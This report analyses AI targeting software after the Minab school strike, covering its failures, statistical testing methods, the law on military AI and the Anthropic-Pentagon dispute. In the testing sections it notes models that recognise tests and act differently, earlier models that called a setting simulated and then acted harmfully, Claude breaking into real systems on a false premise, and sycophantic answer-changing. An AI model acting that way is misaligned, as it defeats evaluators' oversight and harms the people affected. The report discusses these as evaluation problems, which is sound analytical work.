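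This conclusion doesn't depend on AI. The bypassed warnings would support a charge of recklessness even if the target list had been kept on paper. They would also make it harder to blame Maven, because anyone who knows the data are old can't reasonably rely on software that uses them. However, "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission worked mainly from satellite images, videos, documents and the 73 interviews it conducted for its whole report, and it had no access to the American targeting records.

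In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Nearly everyone involved agrees, but this does little to establish how carefully that person reviewed the strike, since someone can approve a strike after an hour's examination or a glance.

### The missing inquiry

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran an Associated Press story in which an official said the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and the general in charge submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers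 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still didn't release them.

Central Command also held back a routine review. Staff assess the damage from a strike in three stages, the last of which covers all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that commanders almost always order this third stage for a noteworthy strike, but hadn't done so for Minab by early July. They had also limited interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the lessons. A US official gave a different reason, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review and that the two couldn't run at the same time.

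Either way, the delay mattered in practice, because a force that doesn't study the effects of its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than in whether a human or a machine decides.

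### More AI as the remedy

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and Central Command has strengthened its procedure for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

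The Minab strike is a good argument for these changes. The school's playground was visible on Google Earth, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. A program that compared every entry with public maps could have flagged the building for review within seconds. Unlike another officer rereading the same entry, it would also have used a source independent of the military database.

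The upgrades also suggest that the staff who expected Maven to flag old data had a technically realistic expectation, although Maven did not do so in February.

But reviewers may now be less careful with targets that Maven doesn't flag. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers who look quickly at all of them find 5. With the new tool, they study only the targets it flags and recognise every error among those. If the tool flags 8 of the 10 wrong targets and 5 percent of the valid ones, reviewers have about 58 cases to study and miss 2 errors instead of 5. If it flags only 4 of the wrong targets, they miss 6, more than they did without the tool. Central Command would need the real figures to know whether its reform works, and it hasn't published any.

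Public sources can also mislead, since they may be out of date and an enemy could list a barracks as a clinic. This is a reason to have the software send doubtful cases to a person instead of deleting them. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't remove targets by itself. Maven also can't correct the military's main databases, so an analyst who finds a school still has to get the entry changed there. In 2019, that step failed.

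A more serious objection is that the military already had warnings. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders bypassed alerts in two databases because they were in a hurry, and they could bypass Maven's alerts for the same reason. More detailed alerts might be harder to ignore, since "this building has a playground" is more alarming than "this entry needs updating". Blocking a strike until someone had recorded an answer to the alert would be more effective. The strengthened procedure for refreshing targets may include a similar rule, but the public description is too general to tell.

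Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Central Command has now asked for some, but it is not yet clear whether it will still use them when a commander wants a thousand targets by morning.

### Which shortcut, and whether slowing down would have helped

Of the three kinds of shortcut in Section 1, the procedural kind has the most support here. Nobody made the required database update for this building, and commanders approved the strike. Several anonymous officials have described parts of this sequence to different news organisations, and no official has publicly given another explanation for the use of the old data.

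The evidence for a mental shortcut is weaker. It is mainly the finding that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated information. That expectation was automation bias if they had no good reason for it, and it may have made skipping the update seem less dangerous. But CNN's sources blame senior commanders who were under pressure to produce targets, and that pressure could explain their decision even if they had no false beliefs about the software.

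It is harder to say whether a slower process without AI would have caught the error. The analysts ran out of time before they reached the lower-priority targets, so with another few weeks they might have reached Minab. But the entry had stayed wrong through years of peace. Staff had reviewed the building without changing the entry, and the New York Times reports that Iran's navy had historically not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. In addition, the Belgrade mistake happened without AI.

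A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of time was partly a matter of priorities. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts for two days. The New York Times reports that two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with such commands. Many had other urgent work, and the full target list was longer than the first day's. But nobody had to discover these sites overnight, so analysts could have begun checking fixed buildings weeks earlier, and comparing a site with a public map takes minutes.

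A slower campaign might have spared the school in another way. If CSIS is right that AI allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day, a force without it would have hit about 100 targets. A site that analysts ranked too low to update might not have made that list. The children would then have been safe that morning because the force struck fewer targets, but the false entry would have stayed in the database. This is speculative, since Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority and planners might have chosen the base anyway.

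Extra time would probably have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the building was being used for at the time. AI probably mattered mainly because it let the command attack more sites than its staff had checked. The command could have used the same software to check more sites, but it seems to have begun doing so only after Minab.

### Whether speed brought success

Klare notes that US officials saw Maven's speed as a way to disable Iranian forces faster than they could recover. The Washington Institute cites Admiral Cooper as saying that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region.

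But on 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported in Newsweek that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. The first day's strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son now led the country. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring success. In August, Arquilla (2026) had similarly written in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI's help.

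Cooper's claim concerns what Iran's forces could still do, while the critics ask whether the war achieved what the United States wanted. The 13,000 strikes must have destroyed a great deal. But Cooper's own standard included Iran's ability to threaten the region, and continued attacks on tankers make it hard to argue that the campaign met that standard. Iran may be much weaker than it was in February but still able to keep a narrow strait closed.

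In July, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. Software can speed up work through a target list, but Iran has a limited number of sites worth attacking. Those that remain are likely to matter less, and in February the lower-priority targets also had the oldest information. A commander who keeps up the pace as the list runs down may therefore gain less from each strike while taking a greater risk of hitting something like the school.

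The habit of counting targets predates AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's problem with remarks by General Curtis LeMay in the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan, neither of whom had anything like Maven. Former officials also told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed. No one can show that a slower campaign would have ended better, because Iran might have used the time to hide its launchers and hit more American bases. The critics' case is strongest against the claim that the number of strikes showed success. By November, US forces had hit more than 13,000 targets, but tankers still couldn't safely use the strait.

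## What testing before deployment would have to show

To judge its changes to Maven, Central Command would need figures from test and evaluation, a military's formal process for checking that a system works before and after fielding it. A convincing test of a targeting tool would have to measure the software, the data it uses and the people who approve its output.

American guidance covers much of this for older kinds of AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises teams that test a system during development, and the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for trials under realistic operating conditions. But the manual excludes generative AI, including large language models, and the guidebook leaves it to future editions. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*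 (2026) gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Pentagon also planned to revise its policies on testing weapons by the end of 2026, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### A claim that a test can refute

No system is dependable under all conditions, so the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for an explicit claim about what a system will do. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so testers have to specify the requirement and the conditions.

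For software that nominates buildings as targets, the claim might be: "Of the buildings in this region that the software nominates from images less than 30 days old, fewer than 1 in 1,000 are in civilian use." A test could refute that. The claim also makes clear when the software is being used outside its tested conditions, as it would have been with the years-old imagery of the Minab school. The testers need a separate limit for military buildings that the software misses, because software that nominated no buildings at all would meet the first limit.

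CNAS (2025) recommends that developers settle such measures with testers and operators early on, since technical scores may not match performance in operations. The tolerable error rate also depends on how often a force will use the tool. For n nominations that each have a probability p of being wrong, Section 4's formula for the chance of at least one mistake becomes:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

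At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a first day with 1,000 targets has a 63 percent chance of including at least one wrong target, and a campaign with 13,000 targets would include about 13. A commander who finds that unacceptable needs a stricter limit, or reviewers who catch most of the errors. Agreeing on the claim might take a few weeks, mostly because commanders, lawyers and analysts have to do it together.

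### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose testers pick n of the software's nominations at random, find out what each building really is, and discover no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is sometimes wrong can get through a short test by luck. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the formula above to model software failures. From the same formula, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the error rate at which a perfect result would be only 5 percent likely:

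(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trials without an error only about 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the tested system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

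A good system can easily fail this test. One that errs once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as the claim requires, but has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. Testers can allow one error, but then they need about 4,750 trials for the same bound. They must decide this beforehand, because someone who extends the test whenever an error appears will eventually pass some systems that should fail.

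Software can process 3,000 images of buildings quickly, but testers need much longer to establish what the buildings are used for, especially in enemy territory, where they can't visit. They may have to use sites in friendly countries or past war zones instead. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to establish each building's use from independent sources, 3,000 buildings take 1,000 hours, or five weeks for a team of five.

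### Trials that resemble each other

The testers could save most of that time by taking 30 images at each of 100 sites. They would still have 3,000 images, but an analyst would need only about 33 hours to identify the sites. However, if the software recognises a building correctly in one image, it will probably do so in the next, so the extra images add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective number of trials:

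effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of images, m is the number per site, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same site. If ρ is 0, every image counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the images from a site count as one. With a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth:

3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194 trials

The bound on the error rate rises from 0.1 percent to 3/194, or about 1.5 percent. More images of the same sites would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would count as only 200 trials. The testers need more sites to bring the bound back to 0.1 percent.

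They also need a value for ρ, which they can't estimate from a test without errors. They could estimate it from an earlier test in which the software made mistakes, or assume the worst case, which is a ρ of 1. In that case, the test counts as 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 percent.

This problem also affects tests of language models. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), a former US Army evaluator, warns that an earlier question can affect a later answer in the same conversation. O'Brien also finds that many published tests ignore this dependence, which can make their confidence intervals misleading.

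### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

An overall error rate can hide a weakness in one kind of weather. If 2,700 of the 3,000 trials are in clear conditions and 300 are in snow, and there are no errors, the upper bound on the error rate in snow alone is 1 percent. A system that works in light snow and in heavy snow may still fail in between. The Department of Defense's developmental test office points out that machine-learning systems often respond chaotically to small changes in their input.

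The manual therefore requires an independent set of test cases that the developers never see. The set must share no cases with the training data and must include examples unlike those in it. Even so, nobody can test every condition thoroughly. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, four kinds of camouflage and three sensors make 240 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would come to 720,000. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual mentions, could cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with netting, in about 20 well-chosen combinations. This is a good way to find conditions that break the software, but it doesn't measure the error rate in each one.

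Simulation can fill some of the gaps in live testing. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, accepts that testing every combat scenario live isn't feasible, but calls for continuously checking simulations against physical tests. Those checks matter especially when developers train a detector on computer-generated pictures of camouflage. If testers use the same program to generate their pictures, the detector may do well on them and still fail on real netting.

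Deception needs a different kind of test, because the 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, and an enemy will look for cases that don't. Testers can ask a separate team to fool the system and record how much effort it took. A commander would learn more from finding out that four people needed three days to disguise a missile launcher as a fuel truck than from an average error rate. The manual requires attacks of this kind, as well as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that the system learns from. An enemy would have more time than a test team of four, which would put in 320 hours over two weeks.

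### Outdated records in the data feed

A test that gives the software correct, current data would have missed the problem at Minab. Testers could instead copy the target database, choose 30 buildings whose use has changed, and restore their old entries. They would then run the whole targeting process on the copy and record who, if anyone, notices each error. Preparing the entries would take 30 hours, at an hour per building.

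The restored entries should vary in difficulty, from buildings where a public map could reveal the change to those where only a new photograph could. If the staff catch the errors that the software flags and miss the rest, they are relying on it as some Central Command staff reportedly did. If they see a warning and approve the target anyway, better software won't fix the problem.

Testers should also check whether corrections reach the people who need them. They could enter a note that a building is now a school in the tool an analyst would normally use, then wait to see when the entry in the targeting database changes. The entry for the Minab school never changed. This test takes almost no staff time, though someone has to decide how long to wait before recording a failure.

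O'Brien suggests a similar test for language models that answer questions from a collection of documents. Testers add obsolete, false or contradictory documents and ask some questions that no document answers. A good system should select the current document and indicate when it has no answer. The manual also calls for test data that may include erroneous inputs. It doesn't prescribe a trial that follows a false record to the officer who approves the strike, although that would be the most direct test of whether the safeguards work together.

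### Planted errors and operational tempo

The people who review the nominations also need to be tested. The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to a system's unexpected behaviour. The clearest way to measure this is to plant wrong nominations among valid ones and count how many of the wrong ones the team stops.

Suppose the reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted errors, or 90 percent. With so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 percent. If 20 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, the reviewers would miss anywhere from fewer than 1 to about 5 of them. Testers would need about 385 planted errors to narrow the interval to about 3 points either side of 90 percent.

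Testers can't save time by making errors more common than they would be in actual use, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. At a realistic error rate of 2 percent, a test with 30 errors needs 1,500 nominations. At the pace in the middle row of Section 2's table, ten reviewers would need one and a half shifts, or 120 working hours in total. A test with 385 errors would take them about 19 shifts. A command could reasonably choose the smaller test if it then plans for a catch rate of 73 percent rather than 90 percent.

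The test should run at the pace the commander intends to use in war, with some of the errors coming late in a shift and an officer waiting for the target. To find out whether the software improves decisions, testers need a comparison group that does the same work without it. They should also count the valid targets that reviewers reject, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

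Surveys are a poor substitute for this. According to the DOT&E report, they are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration, but people may not notice how much advice influences them, as the US cadets in Section 5 showed.

Testers can then combine the results. If up to 1.5 percent of nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch at least 73 percent of the errors, about 4 in 1,000 nominations could still be wrong after review. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the software's own, so the safest errors to plant are ones the software made earlier in the test.

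### What language models add

Testers can mark a label of a building as military or civilian right or wrong. A summary of intercepted messages is harder to score, because every sentence can be accurate while the summary leaves out the message that matters most. O'Brien recommends having a panel of human experts judge such answers. If three experts each spend five minutes per answer, scoring 1,000 answers takes 250 hours of their combined time.

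Many developers use a second language model as the judge, which is much faster. But suppose the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time and the tested model gives 10 bad answers in 1,000. The judge would flag about 9 of the bad answers and 99 of the good ones, so the error rate would appear to be nearly 11 percent when it is actually 1 percent. A judge that shares the tested model's blind spots could instead miss most of the bad answers. O'Brien accepts AI judges for simple tasks with one right answer.

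Testers also have to vary how questions are worded. O'Brien proposes prompts that contain a false assumption, so that a good answer has to contradict the user, and follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the model abandons a correct answer. Both would directly test the tendency, described in Section 4, to agree with the user. For a targeting tool, one group of analysts could ask what a warehouse contains while another asks for evidence that it contains missiles.

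General benchmarks don't settle these questions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, and a tool that looks up documents has a different task. Section 4 explained the advantage of secret test data, which are also used outside the military. In July, the US standards agency NIST introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

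A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The 3/n rule would then apply only to its behaviour in tests. The newer Anthropic models in Section 4, which said the setting was simulated and then acted harmfully, may have looked more dangerous in the test than they are in use. A model that becomes more careful when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Testers can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

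Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same cases with and without clues such as invented place names or the word "exercise". They can rebuild past operations from the original data, or mix test cases into the normal queue of a working system, with a technical block that keeps any planted target from reaching a weapon. If the model's answers change with the clues, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Unchanged answers are encouraging, though the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Much of the public evidence comes from uses other than targeting, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a tool like Maven.

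### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to the version tested. O'Brien notes that small changes to a system can noticeably alter its performance, and recommends repeating the tests after updates. The White House memorandum makes retesting easier by requiring that no company materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

But the updates may come quickly. In January, an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself, called for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also listed test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to rapid deployment. The table adds up the working hours from the examples above for a tool that both nominates buildings and writes summaries. It assumes that the updated version nominates only 60 buildings that the testers haven't already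 identified.

| Part of the test | Hours for the first version | Hours after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing what the nominated buildings are | 1,000 | 20 |
| Trying to deceive the system | 320 | 320 |
| Preparing outdated records | 30 | 30 |
| Reviewing nominations with 30 planted errors | 120 | 120 |
| Scoring 1,000 written answers | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,720 | 740 |

On these assumptions, five people could complete the retest in four weeks. The first test would need eleven people for the same period, after weeks of preparation. A 30-day deadline therefore leaves time for serious retesting if the test materials already exist and the testers get the model on release day. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has gone from one to eight suppliers of advanced AI for its most secret networks, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. The Pentagon has also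 cut its operational test office. If all eight suppliers issued a new model every three months, the retests for this one tool would take nearly 24,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time staff.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will bypass a system if nobody knows how it fails. That is plausible for experienced crews, but people can also trust an untested system too much, as some participants in the drone experiment did when they followed random advice.

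Reusing the same test cases saves time but gradually weakens the test. If developers learn which cases their system failed, they can make it pass those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Repeated attempts are a problem even when the cases stay secret. A version with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-trial test, but if a supplier submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The manual requires the independent test set to grow over time, which helps with the first problem. To address the second, testers can count earlier failures against a supplier and demand a larger test.

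Monitoring has to continue once the system is in use, because conditions can change even if the software doesn't. The manual calls for detecting such drift promptly and supporting a return to an earlier version. The US government has also sought a tool to test and monitor AI models continuously, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. But even with automatic monitoring, someone has to establish whether the nominations are correct. If staff check 100 random nominations a week and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, they will see about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 checks, they would see about 20 instead of 10. Staff should make these checks before strikes where possible, because checking afterwards can protect only people at later targets.

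### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need an error rate far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed, so testing a single copy until its first failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

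Testing could still take too long even if engineers fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward. When Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Even a perfect test record proves little. If every error rate seems equally likely before testing, a system that completes n trials without an error has only about a 50 percent chance of completing the next n without one.

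The argument has less force for targeting software than for flight control, because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, while a targeting cell may handle a thousand nominations a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that a feasible test could show that a very slow system meets even their strict standard, if each trial took a tenth of a second. But they say testers must also determine whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the software.

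The amount of work that testing requires is the main obstacle in targeting. On one set of assumptions in Section 2, the threshold for a wrongful death was one error in 20,000. Showing that a system meets it would take 60,000 independent trials without an error. At 20 minutes per trial, analysts would need 20,000 hours to establish the correct answers. A determined government could do that for one system in one region, but not every month, and not for a warning system that must not mistake a flock of birds for a nuclear attack even once in decades. A good test record therefore can't be the main reason to rely on a machine for a decision like that.

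### Safety arguments, diverse checks and staged fielding

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors that use software have had to find ways to justify more confidence than tests alone can support. One way is a safety argument, which combines test results with other evidence, such as the system's design and mathematical proofs about parts of it. In a targeting system, a simple rule could block any strike whose database entry is more than 90 days old. Developers could prove that this rule always works as written, but nobody can prove that a neural network always recognises a school. The proof would cover only the date in the entry, so the rule would not block a strike based on outdated information if an analyst had renewed the date without looking at the building.

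Safety arguments also depend on how sure the experts are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that these arguments will continue to rely on expert judgment and want to treat the experts' doubt formally. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If nobody knows how often the system would fail if the expert is wrong, a cautious planner has to allow for an overall failure rate of up to about 1 in 100, almost all of which comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt.

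In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's defence science laboratory, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but doubts that this is practical in every case. Where it is practical, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. This seems right for targeting. Testers should measure whether a tool makes one error in a hundred, even though they cannot prove a rate of one in a billion.

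Another response is to use diverse checks. Section 2 showed how much a second check adds if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but testers can't easily show that they are. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A planted-error test with 30 cases wouldn't establish independence for a targeting cell either. Even if every planted error were caught by at least one check, the true rate at which all the checks miss the same error could be as high as about 10 percent.

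A force can gather evidence as it goes by fielding the software in stages. The software might first run in the background while staff make decisions without it. If analysts check 100 of its nominations a day, they complete 3,000 trials in a month. The force could then use it for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as where to send a surveillance drone, and only later for strikes. Commanders learn little about wartime conditions from the early stages, and the later ones can put civilians at risk. A military may also choose to start where mistakes would do it little harm, as it may have done with Maven in Somalia.

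The size of each stage matters as much as the order. A tool that has completed 3,000 trials without an error has about an 80 percent chance of making at least one in a campaign of 13,000 targets, by the same calculation that gave a 50 percent chance for the next n trials. A command that went straight from one month of good results to a campaign of that size should expect errors, and would need reviewers with enough time to catch them.

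## Which decisions AI may shape: rules, practice and proposals

A command that wants to rely on a targeting tool has to follow rules as well as consider the tool's test results. Most rules on military AI were written for weapons, and few clearly apply to software that recommends a target for someone else to attack.

### What the rules cover

| Rule | Binding? | Does it apply to decision support? |
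|---|---|---|
| Duty of precaution in attack | Yes | Yes, through the attack that follows |
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes, for parties to the treaty | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the US military | Probably not |
| Political Declaration on military AI | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No agreed text yet | Probably not |

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This duty of precaution falls on people, so it applies whether a clerk or a language model proposed the target. It sets no maximum error rate, and what is "feasible" depends on the time and means available. Better software can therefore make the duty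 stricter. Once a program can compare a building with public maps in seconds, a commander can hardly argue that there was no time to check.

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software is a means or method of warfare. If it isn't, a state can field it without this review, although one fault in the software could send many lawful missiles to the wrong places.

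The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon told reporters when the directive came out that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

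The directive covers only weapon systems, which probably leaves out Maven. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, but they don't need the senior approvals. So if Maven suggests a building and an officer selects it, a missile can hit it without senior officials having reviewed the missile or the software. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive quotes, apply by contrast to all of the department's AI. They require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. That requirement would be hard to meet for a general language model that staff consult about whatever comes up, but the principles set no numerical standards for the tests.

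There is also no formal definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The article also says it is unclear where AI that offers commanders courses of action would fall under the directive. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was in early September, so the 2023 wording may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already.

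The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is broader because it covers military AI in general, but weaker because it is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to test systems rigorously within their intended uses and to train the people who use or approve them, partly to reduce automation bias, which no other text in the table mentions by name.

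In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a conference of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave an expert group two more years on 21 November 2026 to work on an "instrument". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the states will decide only after it is drafted whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding text or were open to it. But the conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

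Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty and calls the result a failure. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended it as a significant step forward. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty.

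Even the stronger draft would probably have left most decision-support software unregulated. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, suggests that such software is hard to regulate because a judgment that forms part of a process is much harder to isolate than a physical weapon, which a state can ban or restrict. The duty of precaution is therefore the main binding rule on tools like Maven, and it leaves the commander to decide how much checking is enough.

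### Less testing and faster fielding

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued in a memo that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save some $300 million a year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The office mostly oversees tests that the armed services carry out, so losing half its staff doesn't mean that half the testing has stopped. But on Section 8's assumptions, retesting one targeting tool every quarter for eight suppliers would occupy about 13 people. An office of 46 that also oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles can't look closely at many such tools.

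The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 set a 30-day target for fielding new models and stated that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. That could be true for software that sorts spare parts but not for software that chooses targets, and the department-wide deadline covers both. On the same day, Hegseth instructed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

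The pace hasn't slowed since. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on new guidance for setting up the command, which Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

Congress has considered firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify more of what the phrase requires. People would have to be able to intervene in systems or shut them down, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The records and the register would help with the problem described in Section 6, that outsiders could not tell which strikes had used AI.

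The draft deals with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it could reach further than the directive, depending on how the final law defines the systems it covers. It would also add to the test office's work, while the budget request would give the office fewer resources. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. In the summer, Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not opposed to it.

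### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" and wanted to keep contract terms barring the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, and that supplying them for this purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. He didn't object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable.

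The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use AI in that way, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Unlike a company, officials answer to Congress and the courts. A commander who depends on a model also needs to know that its maker won't withdraw it during a war. After Anthropic held out, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the label in March.

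The public evidence supports Anthropic on reliability. The models in Section 4 gave different answers to the same question, and Claude broke into real computer systems because it kept acting on a false premise. The Pentagon has the better argument on authority, since it would be odd for the limits on a country's weapons to depend on which company won the contract. But a lawful use can still fail often, and somebody has to measure how often. The Pentagon would have a more convincing case if it had not cut the office that evaluates such measurements.

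The two sides disagreed about much less than the publicity suggested. Anthropic had not objected to its model summarising intelligence and helping staff plan operations, as Claude did inside Maven. The company drew the line between software that recommends and software that attacks, so the protection this limit offers depends on a person checking the recommendation. One supplier's refusal would not keep language models out of targeting. Court filings in June showed that Maven had also used a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, during the Iran campaign.

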